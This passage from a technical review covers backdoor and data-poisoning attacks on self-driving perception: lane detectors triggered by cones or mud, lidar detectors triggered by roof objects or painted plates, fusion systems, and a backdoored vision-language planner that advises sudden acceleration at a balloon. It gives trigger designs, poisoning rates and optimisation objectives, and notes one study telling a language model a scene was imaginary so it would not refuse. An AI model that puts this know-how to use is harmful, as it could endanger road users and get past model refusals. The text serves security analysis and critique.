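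These figures overstate the attack's success, because an attack that fails completely does not score zero on this measure. When the researchers used a white square as the trigger on the polynomial detector, the attack scored about 53% under every condition, with no sign that the square had any effect. The score was probably this high because a lane line often does not reach all the fixed heights. The missing points are the same in the true and false annotations, and the scoring seems to count them as matches. A score of 55% therefore means that the cones had practically stopped working.

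### Mud of any shape

Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, BadLANE, whose trigger has no fixed shape. They took the brown colours from pictures of mud and used them to fill random, ragged shapes. Each trigger had 900 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, scattered over a square of 100 by 100 pixels at a random position. Since position and outline changed from picture to picture, colour was the most consistent cue for the detector to learn.

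They falsified the annotations in four ways. The table compares the average success rates of the cones and the mud across changes in position, shape, viewpoint, size and weather. Each range covers four detectors.

| Attack | Change to the annotations | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Delete all the lines | 34–47% | 91–97% |
| Straightening | Continue each line straight ahead where it should curve | 87–95% | 87–95% |
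| Rotation | Turn each line by 4.5° around its starting point | 66–84% | 67–95% |
| Offset | Shift all the lines sideways by 60 pixels | 67–72% | 83–95% |

The disappearance attack gives the clearest comparison, because a failed attack scores much lower on it. The straightening attack provides almost no evidence of the trigger's effect. Most motorway lines are already nearly straight, so a detector that ignores the trigger also scores well.

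Rain, shadow and glare change the colour of mud, and the researchers used meta-learning to prepare for this. In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can later learn a similar one from few examples. Here, each task combines a road picture *x* with mud as it would look in particular weather, *t*ₑ. A generator network produces a patch *t*ₘ for the picture and trains to minimise

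$$\lVert f(x+t_m) - f(x+t_e)\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert f(x+t_m) - f(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where *f* computes the internal features of a clean detector of the same type as the victim's. The first term rewards a patch that has the same effect on these features as the mud. The second rewards a patch that makes the picture differ from the original road, with λ setting its weight. After a few steps on each of several tasks, the generator's weights move towards the average of the results, so they do not suit just one kind of weather. Most of the poisoned pictures contain patches from this generator, and a smaller number contain simulated mud in different conditions.

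Without meta-learning, the attack's average success rate in changed weather was 5 to 10 percentage points lower. Meta-learning made little difference when the mud moved or changed shape, and on two detectors the attack did slightly better without it. The random shapes and positions mattered more in these cases. On LaneATT, replacing them with a fixed brown square lowered the success rate from 92% to 71%.

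BadLANE requires more of the attacker than the traffic-cone attack does. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images, or about 360, and the attacker must know the type of detector in order to train the generator. With 1% poisoned, the offset attack scored between 67% and 88%.

### A small robot on a model road

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues used a JetBot, a small two-wheeled robot with a camera, on an indoor model road. The robot ran the backdoored LaneATT and drove along a straight stretch at 1 km/h. The triggers were A4-sized stickers with a mud pattern, or dirt covering up to 10% of the camera lens. An attack counted as successful if the robot left its lane. They made 20 runs for each combination of trigger and viewing conditions.

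| Conditions | No trigger | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera level | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The runs without a trigger show that the robot could normally stay in its lane. The experiment did not test a robot without a backdoor on the muddy road, so the mud may have caused some of the deviations by confusing the detector rather than by triggering the backdoor.

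This kind of robot can leave the road even without poisoning. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drove a JetBot with LaneATT and no backdoor around four routes on a model road. It completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions, but only 9 of 40 when they added shadows or textured patches that imitated road damage. These routes included bends, so the failure rates are not directly comparable with those for mud.

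The digital results are better evidence for the backdoor, because ordinary confusion would rarely shift all the lines by the 60 pixels the attacker wanted.

### Real cones on closed roads

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tried to make both the poisoned pictures and the physical test more realistic. They first looked for the place in each training picture where a trigger would have most effect. For each pixel, they added up how strongly the detector's loss *L* responds to a small change in each of its colour values:

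$$M(i,j) = \sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right|$$

They chose the spot on the road where *M* was highest. An image-generating model then added a patch of mud or a traffic cone there, with penalties for distorting the lane lines or the surroundings. Compared with random placement, choosing the spot this way raised the success rate by an average of 3 percentage points on LaneATT and 7 on another detector.

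The physical test used 100 photographs of two types of cone, taken in four places on closed roads by day and by night. The offset attack on LaneATT had a success rate of 57%. Editing the photographs to add rain lowered the rate to 45%, adding blur lowered it to 48%, and adding objects that blocked the view lowered it to 49%. In another 50 photographs, with real mud, the success rate was 62%. In digital tests on CULane, a dataset with more city traffic than TuSimple, the success rate with cones was about 70% to 74% on the same type of detector.

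Liao and colleagues define success by lane points, as Zhang and colleagues do. If they applied this definition to the photographs, 57% does not mean that the attack worked in 57 of them. Failed attacks score well above zero on CULane too, where a mud trigger confined to 10 by 10 pixels scored 32% and a plain white square in the corner of the picture scored 47%, about as much as the real cones in simulated bad weather.

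The two experiments measured different things, so the gap between 57% and the robot's 90% to 95% doesn't show that mud is a better trigger than cones. Mud scored only 62% on the closed roads. The attack on the robot counted as a success if the robot left its lane in either direction at any point during a run. On the closed roads, each photograph was scored separately, and the detector had to place the lines close to the positions the attacker had chosen. An attack that works in only half of all frames could still push a slow robot out of its lane on most runs.

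The scenes also differed. The robot always drove along the same straight stretch indoors, where a sheet of A4 paper is large compared with the lane. The photographs included night scenes, pedestrians and other vehicles. Liao and colleagues attribute their lower rate to not having retrained the detector on pictures from these roads. They did not connect the detector to a vehicle, so their results show how it misplaces lines but not what a car would do.

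### From a wrong lane to a wrong turn

A lane detector processes many pictures each second, and the rest of the driving system can often correct for a brief error. Software may average the lines over several pictures, reject a lane of implausible width or check the result against a map. *LSM* (2024), a proposed safety measure for lane detection, therefore counts a sideways error only if it lasts for a minimum distance. The allowed error depends on the widths of the car and the lane. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) proposes measuring how far the car would drift instead of how many detected lane points are correct. None of the three backdoor studies used such a measure.

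A rough calculation shows what the 60-pixel offset could mean on a road. In an image, a shift of β pixels at distance *Z* corresponds to a sideways shift of

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta Z}{f}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, the lines move by 0.6 m at a distance of 10 m and by 2.4 m at 40 m. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. Whether it leaves the lane would therefore depend on how far ahead the steering software aims, and on how long the error lasts.

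With the same camera, a patch of mud 1 m wide and 10 m away spans 100 pixels, the trigger's size in the poisoned pictures. At 50 km/h, the car reaches the patch 0.7 seconds later. The backdoor may activate earlier, since the mud trigger also worked at other sizes in the digital tests, but the time is still short. Dirt on the lens, however, stays in view and could keep the error going indefinitely.

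Experiments without backdoors show that lane-detection errors can affect steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack*, by Sato, Shen and colleagues, describes OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that people install in ordinary cars, as a production system that finds lanes with a camera and a neural network, and compares its performance to Tesla's Autopilot. An earlier related study, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), used adversarial patches that look like dirt on the road to make a lane-keeping system cross the lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds, which leaves an inattentive driver hardly any time to react.

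Ordinary damage or tyre marks on the road can be enough to steer a car off course. In the 2026 benchmark, the researchers connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and ran eight scenes five times each. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. A shift of that size could bring the car to the line on a narrow local road, but would leave about 0.6 m to spare in a 3.6 m lane. With road damage, the car exceeded the limit in 92.31% of frames, and in a scene with tyre marks it hit a wall.

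An attacker may have to influence a car for much longer to control where it goes. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked driving models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. They put a screen showing adversarial patches on the back of a vehicle in front of the victim. Because the victim could return to its route after a single wrong frame, the attacking vehicle monitored its response and changed the patch accordingly. In simulation, this brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Two cones or a patch of mud can't adjust in this way, but a saboteur might only need to steer the car briefly towards oncoming traffic.

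No one appears to have published a test of a lane-detection backdoor in a car that also uses a detailed map or a second type of sensor, such as lidar. If a robotaxi's camera detects a left-hand bend where its map shows a right-hand one, the mismatch is a good reason for the system to discount the camera. Driver-assistance systems that rely on the camera to find lanes are probably more vulnerable, but the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

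Traffic lights would be another obvious target, since a car that mistakes red for green could drive into a junction. No physical backdoor for camera-based traffic-light detectors seems to have been published, and the closest work concerns adversarial patches. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes attacks that use a printed patch hung under the light like a poster, tested on a mobile light for construction sites and on a fixed one. It also notes that automated vehicles typically combine several sources of information to recognise traffic lights, so a camera error alone might not be enough to mislead the vehicle.

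### Cones and mud that nobody planted

Han and colleagues chose an unusual arrangement of cones to avoid false activations, but they report no tests with a single cone or with two upright ones. Roadworks have many cones, and some fall over. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in 129 pictures of their clean data. Training on such pictures can make a detector ignore ordinary cones, as training on correctly labeled photographs of other bandanas did for bandanas in face recognition. The attacker also has to collect the cones afterwards and, as *FIGhost* points out, risks being caught doing so.

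Mud is a bigger problem because Liao and colleagues found no mud-like textures in their clean data, so the detector had no examples of harmless mud to learn from. They report a false-positive rate of 8.2% for TuSimple, but this seems to describe how well a similarity check separates triggers from harmless patterns, not how often the detector misplaces a lane.

Zhang and colleagues wanted BadLANE to respond to unfamiliar mud patterns, and in digital tests it responded to ten of them. This makes the attack easier to carry out but also very hard to control. Suppose a car passes a suitable patch of mud once every 500 km and the backdoor activates 90% of the time, as with the robot. A car driven 15,000 km a year would then misread its lane 27 times a year without any attacker nearby. This would happen far more often on farm roads or near building sites, and in winter a dirty lens could activate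 the backdoor for a whole journey.

The manufacturer would soon hear about this, but might not suspect sabotage, because detectors without a backdoor also make mistakes on shadows and damaged roads. It would naturally respond by collecting pictures of muddy roads, annotating them correctly and retraining the detector, which might weaken the backdoor by accident. An attacker could add such pictures from the start to make the backdoor more selective. The trigger would then have to differ reliably from ordinary mud, for example in colour or shape, and might again fail when the light or the viewpoint changes.

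## Objects and coatings seen by lidar

Lidar detectors work from the positions of surfaces and how strongly they reflect laser light, so the triggers for these detectors are solid objects or reflective coatings. A patch of mud would make a poor trigger because it changes the colour of a road but hardly its shape.

### From laser pulses to boxes

A lidar on the roof of a car sends out pulses of infrared light in many directions and times their echoes. The light travels to a surface and back, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance of

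$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds, for example, comes from 30 m away. This distance and the direction of the pulse give the position of a point in three dimensions. The sensor also records the strength of the echo, or intensity. Each point is therefore a set of four numbers, and one sweep of the surroundings produces a point cloud of roughly 100,000 points.

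Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so a car 40 m away gets about a quarter as many points as the same car at 20 m, and a small trigger may get hardly any.

A detector first groups this irregular list of points into a regular structure. The PIXOR detector lays a grid over the scene and marks the cells that contain points. VoxelNet and SECOND use small 3D cells, and PointPillars uses vertical columns. A neural network then outputs a class, a confidence score and a 3D box for each object it finds. Seven numbers define the box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces.

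People annotate the training data with the same kind of boxes. Most of the studies below use KITTI, a public collection of lidar and camera recordings of street scenes. An attacker can delete boxes from the annotations, as in the T-shirt attack, or shrink them so that the detector underestimates the size of cars with the trigger.

### Luggage on the roof

The first backdoors for point clouds attacked models that classify a single object. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) used a small cluster of extra points as the trigger. The cluster could correspond to a real object in the scene, and the attack had a success rate of at least 87%.

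In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to whole street scenes and tested it with real objects. Their attacker supplies some of the training data so that a self-driving car will miss a vehicle with a certain object on its roof.

To make the poisoned data, the researchers simulated the laser beams that would hit the object, added the resulting points to the roofs of cars in recorded scenes, and deleted those cars' bounding boxes. They used a surrogate model to find the position on the roof where the object most changed the model's features for the car. In digital tests with 14% of the training frames poisoned, a ball with a radius of 0.4 m hid 92% of cars from PIXOR when placed in the chosen position and 74% when placed in random positions. Smaller balls hid fewer cars.

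A car without a box is easy to notice, so the researchers also developed a version with fake vehicles. They shifted the points of a real car until the cluster no longer looked like a car but still produced similar features in the surrogate:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; D\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\delta})\big) \;-\; \lambda\, d_v(v,\, v+\delta)$$

Here *v* is the set of points on the real car and δ contains the shifts. The scene is *x* with the real car and *x*<sub>δ</sub> with the fake one. The function *f* computes the features of each scene, and *D* is the distance between the two scenes' features. The second term, with weight λ, rewards a difference in shape. The attacker puts the trigger on the fake vehicles and hides them among other clusters of similar density. All the real cars keep their correct boxes.

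Fifty people recruited online searched these scenes for vehicles, and only 13.5% of their observations identified a fake one. The study does not report how often the same people recognised real cars, which can also be hard for a layperson to find in a point cloud.

In the physical test, the researchers drove a lidar-equipped car towards a black Honda saloon, from 30 m away to 5 m. The table shows how often the backdoored detector missed the Honda.

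| Object on the roof | Frames | Boxes deleted in training | Fake vehicles in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag, 1.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 m | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Cargo bag, Honda moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Exercise ball, radius 0.4 m | 130 | 97% | 89% |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |

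Most of the attacks on other sensors succeeded less often in the physical test than in the digital one, but here the success rates were about the same in both, probably because the Honda was never more than 30 m away and a large bag at that distance produces many lidar points. The frames also came from a few drives towards a single car, so they are far from independent.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a detector without a backdoor misses a car with a bag on its roof. They mention earlier work in which a specially shaped object on the roof hid a car from such a detector. An ordinary bag would probably have a weaker effect, but the car's unusual outline, rather than the backdoor, could account for some of the 96%.

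A cardboard box or a suitcase can also trigger the backdoor, so the attack is easier to carry out because the attacker does not need exactly the right object. The detector could also miss the car of a family driving on holiday with a suitcase on the roof. As a possible defence, the researchers added correctly annotated cars with various roof objects to the training data, which lowered the bag's success rate from 94% to between 72% and 77%.

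*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents another attack on lidar detectors. The attack makes small handcrafted changes to the point cloud and does not depend on a trigger of a particular shape.

### Why a rough coating works better than a mirror

A large bag on a car's roof is conspicuous. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a metal plate of about 20 by 30 cm on the rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign and coated with paint containing titanium dioxide, a common white pigment. The materials cost less than $10. In the main attack, the plate makes the detector draw too small a box around the car.

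A lidar's laser and receiver are side by side, so the sensor registers only light that returns the way it came. A mirror-like plate sends light back to the sensor only when the two face each other almost directly. A rough white surface scatters light in all directions, so some of it returns at almost any tilt.

To simulate the plate in the training data, the researchers used a model of rough surfaces that Oren and Nayar published in 1994. It treats the surface as a mass of tiny facets with random tilts. In its standard simplified form, the reflectance is

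$$R = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\Big(A + B\,\max(0, \cos\Delta\phi)\,\sin\alpha\,\tan\beta\Big)$$

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2(\sigma^2+0.33)}, \qquad B = \frac{0.45\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+0.09}$$

Here ρ is the share of the light that the surface scatters, and σ is the surface's roughness, measured as the spread of its facets' tilts in radians. Of the angles that the incoming and outgoing light make with the perpendicular to the surface, α is the larger and β is the smaller. The angle Δφ is the one between the directions of the incoming and outgoing light, as seen from directly above the surface.

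Someone editing a recorded point cloud usually doesn't know these angles, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the terms that contain them with averages. If all values of Δφ are equally likely, its cosine is positive half the time, and those positive values average 2/π. The first term counts negative values as zero, so its average is 1/π.

For the other term, they assumed that the light arrives and leaves at the same angle θ, so that sin α tan β becomes sin²θ / cos θ. They averaged this over the hemisphere, giving each angle the weight cos θ sin θ. The weighted term is sin³θ, whose integral from 0 to 90 degrees is 2/3. The weights integrate to 1/2, so the average is 4/3.

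This gives a formula without any angles:

$$R \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

For titanium dioxide, the researchers use ρ = 0.95 and σ = 0.70. This gives *A* = 0.701 and *B* = 0.380, and a reflectance of 0.302 × (0.701 + 0.161), or about 0.26. Every simulated point on the plate gets the same value, whatever the angle.

The averaged formula follows from the standard model, but the paper's full model adds sin α tan β where the standard model multiplies by it. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because the same calculation would give 0.65 with it.

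The average over Δφ is a more serious problem. Because the laser and the receiver are side by side, Δφ is always close to zero and its cosine is close to 1. The factor of 1/π should therefore be 1, which raises the reflectance from 0.26 to 0.37.

The case for a rough coating still holds. The echo from a tilted plate also weakens in proportion to cos θ, so its strength at Δφ = 0 is proportional to *A* cos θ + *B* sin²θ. By this calculation, the painted plate returns 91% as much light at 60 degrees as head-on. A perfectly smooth matte surface would return 50%, and a mirror would return almost none.

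The researchers also adjusted the number of simulated points to the car's distance, since a real lidar records fewer points on a distant plate.

### What the 93.50% measures

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained their detectors on KITTI with 15% of the training frames poisoned. For the physical test, they mounted a lidar above a camera and went outdoors to record a vehicle with the plate from various distances and angles. This produced about 500 pairs of point clouds and images, which they annotated by hand.

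The attack succeeded 93.87% of the time on VoxelNet, 94.00% on SECOND, 90.23% on PointPillars, and 95.91% on MVX-Net, which combines lidar with a camera. The average is 93.50%. Success seems to mean that the box became smaller, but the paper does not say how much smaller it had to be.

The test was probably much smaller than 500 frames. Many of the rates are multiples of 1/49; 95.91%, for example, is 47 out of 49. The success rates from the left, from straight behind and from the right match 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28, which add up to 46 out of 49, the rate for VoxelNet. If the test used only 49 boxes, each box changes the rate by about two percentage points.

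On MVX-Net, the attack succeeded 95.91% of the time with intensities calculated by the reflectance model and 91.83% with random intensities, a difference of two boxes. A fixed intensity of 0.5 did worse, at 79.59%. Leaving out the intensity calculation lowered the success rate to 82% on MVX-Net, 84% on VoxelNet, 57% on SECOND and 53% on PointPillars. The paper does not report results with random intensities for the three lidar-only detectors.

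*MOBA*'s reported advantage of more than 41 percentage points is also hard to interpret. It matches the gap between 93.50% and the average of three other attacks' results. Two of these are on VoxelNet, 49.72% for *BadLiDet* and 43.28% for the roof-object attack. The third is 63.26% on MVX-Net, for a camera-based attack from *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). When *MOBA* is compared with each attack on the same detector, the gaps are about 47, 54 and 33 points, respectively.

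The comparison tested all three older methods with *MOBA*'s plate instead of their own triggers. The roof-object attack succeeded 34% to 43% of the time in this comparison, but 96% of the time in its own physical test with a cargo bag. The comparison therefore shows that the older methods simulate a small reflective plate poorly, but it does not show that they fail in the physical world.

The success rate depended heavily on the material of the real plate. It was 78% with copper instead of titanium dioxide, 37% with aluminium, and 46% to 51% with paper signs of various colours. The researchers' scoring formula had ranked aluminium second, ahead of copper and paper. Titanium dioxide also had an advantage in this test, because the poisoned data simulated only its reflectance.

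The result for paper signs suggests that the backdoor could be triggered by accident, since many parents have a "Baby on Board" sign on their car. If an ordinary sign shrinks the bounding box about half the time, the operator of a self-driving fleet might well notice the problem. Some boxes might also shrink without any backdoor, but the study reports no test of the signs on an untampered detector.

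### Turning a cyclist into a car

All the lidar attacks so far require someone to submit altered data. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who would only have to put an object next to cars on a public street. Vehicles collecting training data would record the object and the cars as they drove past, and annotators would correctly label the cars. The detector might then associate the object with cars and later mistake a cyclist carrying it for a car.

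As in other clean-label attacks, an ordinary object would probably not be enough. Parsons and Li therefore designed a trigger that has features of a car for a detector but does not look like one. They trained a surrogate detector, 3DSSD, on another driving dataset and then on cars from KITTI. The trigger started as 250 random points in a sphere with a radius of 1 m. They then moved the points to minimise

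$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{den}}\,\big]$$

over scenes *x* that contain cars, with the trigger added. The first term is small when the surrogate confidently detects a car at the trigger, the second when the predicted car is centred on it, and the third when the surrogate proposes several boxes nearby. The surrogate works directly on points, so small movements of the points have a smooth effect on its output, which makes this optimisation possible.

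They added the trigger to cars in 16 of 3,260 training frames, or 0.5%, and retrained an existing PointPillars model on the data. In the digital test, they added the trigger to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer found the person and found a car within 3 m. This happened for 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists, an average of 73%.

A random sphere of points, added to the training data in the same way, had an average success rate of 42%, so the optimisation made a clear difference to how often a car appeared. The person disappeared about equally often with either trigger, 99% of the time with the optimised one and 100% with the random one. The trigger adds 1,000 points, because the researchers copied each of the 250 points four times with slight shifts. That may be more points than the lidar recorded on the person, so the trigger could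 hide someone even from an unpoisoned detector.

Parsons and Li report no test on an unpoisoned detector. This omission matters more than in the earlier studies because Parsons and Li optimised the trigger to make an untampered surrogate detect a car, which is also how one would design an adversarial attack. Poisoning more data did not help much. The highest success rate among 360 combinations of settings was 83%, with 5% or 12% of the frames poisoned. Much of the 73% success rate might therefore remain without any poisoning.

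The attack was weaker on SECOND, even though the researchers poisoned 10% of the frames and counted cars up to 5 m away. The optimised trigger succeeded 47.5% of the time, less often than the random sphere at 56.5%. These figures include detections with a confidence as low as 0.1. When the researchers required a confidence of 0.5, the optimised trigger succeeded 25.5% of the time and the random sphere 8%.

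They inserted the trigger digitally in every test and say it is an open question whether a physical version would be practical. They suggest building it from chrome balls on thin black struts, which a pedestrian could wear as a backpack or a cyclist could mount on a rear rack. Their illustration shows a device about 0.4 m across with 30 balls. The trigger with the 73% success rate started as a sphere 2 m across, and misclassification was rare at any diameter up to 1.8 m.

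A real lidar would also have difficulty reproducing the points. If its beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they are 14 cm apart at a distance of 20 m, so most balls 2 cm wide would fall between them. A chrome ball also scatters light widely, so little of it returns to the sensor. In the poisoned frames, the trigger appears to be centred on the car, which would put many of its points inside the bodywork, where an object standing next to the car could not produce them.

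### What each attacker has to control

| Attack | Training data | Annotations | Knowledge of the victim's system | Object needed at run time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Submits altered point clouds | Deletes boxes, or adds fake vehicles without boxes | Type of detector | Bag or ball on a car roof | Digital and physical |
| *MOBA* | Alters part of a public dataset | Shrinks or deletes boxes | Wavelength of the lidar | Painted plate on a rear window | Physical |
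| *MIRAGE* | Places objects where others will record them | None | None of the detector, but some similar data | Reflectors on a person or bicycle | Digital |

Parsons and Li list the roof-object attack as needing no knowledge of the victim's detector, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows its architecture. Parsons and Li also class it as a dirty-label attack, which is accurate when the attacker deletes boxes. The version with fake vehicles comes close to a clean-label attack, since the annotations of all the real cars are correct.

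*MIRAGE* requires the least access in principle, but its experiments did not test an attack with such limited access. The researchers edited the training files themselves, and the 16 poisoned frames were among those they had used to optimise the trigger. An attacker on the street would not know which cars would end up in the training data or from what angle the lidar would record them.

### Whether a camera protects the system

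Many self-driving cars have both lidar and cameras. A car that is missing from the lidar's output might still be obvious in the camera image, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining sensors as a defence. They also suggest that an attacker might respond by adding a coloured sticker to the object on the roof, but they did not test either idea.

How much protection a camera offers depends on how the system combines camera and lidar data. MVX-Net projects each lidar point onto the camera image and attaches the image features from that spot to the point. A single network then uses the combined data to predict the boxes.

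This process discards most of a trigger that appears only in the camera image. In *BadFusion*, a sticker covered 225 pixels (15 by 15), but usually only 25 to 35 of them coincided with a lidar point. The set of coinciding pixels also changed between frames, so a detailed pattern would look different each time.

The researchers solved this with a solid-colour sticker, placed where the lidar points on the car are densest. A solid colour looks the same whichever pixels remain. An attacker may not have the lidar data at run time, so the researchers trained a separate model to find this place from the camera image. The table compares the attack with three earlier camera-based ones. All four poisoned 15% of the training data and aimed to shrink the boxes. The numbers in brackets are detection scores on clean data (mean average precision, out of 100). Without a backdoor, these scores were 94 to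 95.

| Attack | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | EPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptimizedTrigger | 49% (19) | 5% (95) | 95% (95) |
| BadDet | 39% (36) | 7% (96) | 6% (95) |
| UntarOD | 47% (65) | 8% (94) | 92% (95) |
| BadFusion | 95% (89) | 91% (95) | 92% (96) |

Focals Conv-F resisted all three earlier attacks. On MVX-Net, they mostly damaged the detector, which often shrank boxes whether or not the trigger was present. EPNet blends the image features around each lidar point, so pixels between the points also have an effect, and two of the attacks worked almost as well as they might without lidar. Fusion can therefore weaken a camera trigger by accident, but an attacker who knows this can get around it.

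All of these tests were digital. The software could also move the sticker to the best place in every frame, whereas a real sticker stays where it is while the lidar points around it change. When the sticker was mostly one colour, like an emoji, the success rate on MVX-Net fell to 80%.

*MOBA* physically tests the opposite case, in which the trigger was added to the point clouds in the training data but not to the camera images. The plate still shrank the box 95.91% of the time on MVX-Net, slightly more often than on the lidar-only detectors. The attack that makes the car disappear succeeded 58.33% of the time on MVX-Net, compared with 95.33% on VoxelNet. The camera may have helped MVX-Net detect the car, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

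A clean camera image offers little protection in these systems, probably because the network learns from the annotations how much weight to give each sensor. If the annotations are false whenever the plate appears in the lidar data, the network can reduce its training error by ignoring the camera in those cases.

A system with separate detectors for the camera and the lidar might be safer, because it could compare their outputs. Neither study tested such a system. The comparison would help most if the two detectors had different training data, since someone who can falsify the annotations for both could also plant a backdoor in both. The software would still need a rule for when only one detector finds a car. Braking every time would be cautious but could cause many unnecessary stops.

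### Perception shared between vehicles

Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect, so that one car can, for example, warn another about a pedestrian behind a lorry. In the system described in *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026), each vehicle converts its point cloud into a map of features and sends it to the others. The receiving vehicle merges these maps with its own and runs a detector on the result.

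A dishonest participant in collaborative perception can alter the map it shares to hide real objects or add false ones. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* that this sharing makes collaborative perception more vulnerable than a single vehicle's perception. These attacks target an untampered model at run time, so they need neither poisoned training data nor a physical trigger.

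A backdoor can also enter through data shared between vehicles. Parsons and Li describe BadMDA, a 2025 attack in which a participating vehicle sends manipulated feature maps while the victim's model is adapting to new surroundings, so the model learns to miss certain objects. The attacker leaves the annotations unchanged but needs access to the model's architecture and internal features, which an outsider would not normally have.

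Sharing between vehicles could also help against a physical trigger. A car behind the vehicle with *MOBA*'s plate might get the wrong box, while a car in front, which cannot detect the plate, gets the right one. But a bag on the roof is visible from all sides, so vehicles running the same backdoored model could all miss the car carrying it.

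## Everyday objects that redirect vision-language planners

Backdoors in lane and lidar detectors change what a car perceives, but separate software still decides how to drive. Some newer driving systems and robots use a vision-language model (VLM) to help decide what to do. The VLM takes an image and a question, such as what the safe action is, and outputs text, which other software converts into braking, steering or arm movements.

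A backdoor in a VLM gives an attacker more choice than one in a detector, because it can link an object to any sentence, including an instruction or a series of steps, rather than just change a label or a box. The model could accurately describe a child with a balloon and still recommend accelerating. Comparing sensors would not necessarily expose the attack, since a second sensor that confirmed the child's position would not contradict the description.

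### A red balloon and the advice to accelerate

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor of this kind called BadVLMDriver. They assume the attacker supplies the VLM and fully controls its training.

The researchers started with 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of street scenes. They used an image-editing model to add the trigger to each picture with a short instruction, such as "Add a traffic cone in the street", so nobody had to put real cones on roads. To produce the false replies, they first asked an untampered VLM for the safe action in each edited picture, such as slowing down to keep a distance from the cone. They then had a language model replace that action with "brake suddenly" or "accelerate suddenly" and keep the other words. They also told the language model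 that the scene was imaginary, to make it less likely to refuse.

They paired each edited picture with the original, along with the untampered VLM's normal reply to it. In simplified notation, training minimised

$$L(\theta) = -\alpha \sum_{(\hat{x},\,\hat{y})} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid \hat{x}, q) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, q)$$

where *q* is the question, *x̂* and *ŷ* are an edited picture and its false reply, and *x* and *y* are the original picture and its normal reply. The weight α sets the balance between the two. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so the model learns a whole sentence where a classifier would learn one label.

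The attack needed both the varied replies and the paired originals to keep the model from giving dangerous advice on ordinary pictures. With a football as the trigger and acceleration as the target, the backdoored model gave that advice on 0.5% of ordinary pictures. The rate rose to 82.7% when the researchers used one fixed sentence for all the false replies, and to 100% when they left out the originals.

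The table shows the digital results on 1,000 other nuScenes pictures for two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The numbers in brackets are false activations on unedited pictures.

| Trigger | Advice | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Accelerate suddenly | 89.5% (1.1%) | 78.7% (0.0%) |
| Balloon | Brake suddenly | 80.4% (0.3%) | 71.0% (2.9%) |
| Traffic cone | Accelerate suddenly | 87.6% (1.6%) | 66.8% (0.0%) |
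| Traffic cone | Brake suddenly | 89.3% (3.7%) | 74.2% (2.4%) |
| Football | Accelerate suddenly | 65.2% (0.5%) | 66.4% (0.2%) |
| Football | Brake suddenly | 70.5% (1.1%) | 67.4% (3.5%) |

Roses and fire hydrants worked 57% to 70% of the time. In another table, the success rate for the balloon with acceleration on LLaVA-1.5 is 83.3% rather than 89.5%, perhaps because that figure comes from a different training run.

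The same editing model inserted the triggers into the pictures used for training and for this test. It may leave faint traces, and the VLM could have learned to respond to those instead of the object. Real photographs are therefore an important check. Ni and colleagues used 150, some their own and some from the internet. Of these, 100 showed people holding balloons, 25 showed traffic cones and 25 showed footballs. The backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the balloon photographs, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the balloon itself. A matching set of photographs of people without balloons would have made this more certain, but the study does not describe one.

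All these rates are for text output, and no car, real or simulated, acted on the advice. In the systems Ni and colleagues have in mind, conventional planning software converts the VLM's advice into control signals, and it might refuse to accelerate towards a pedestrian. It would probably be less likely to block advice to brake suddenly, which could still cause a rear-end collision.

### Graffiti and a translated question

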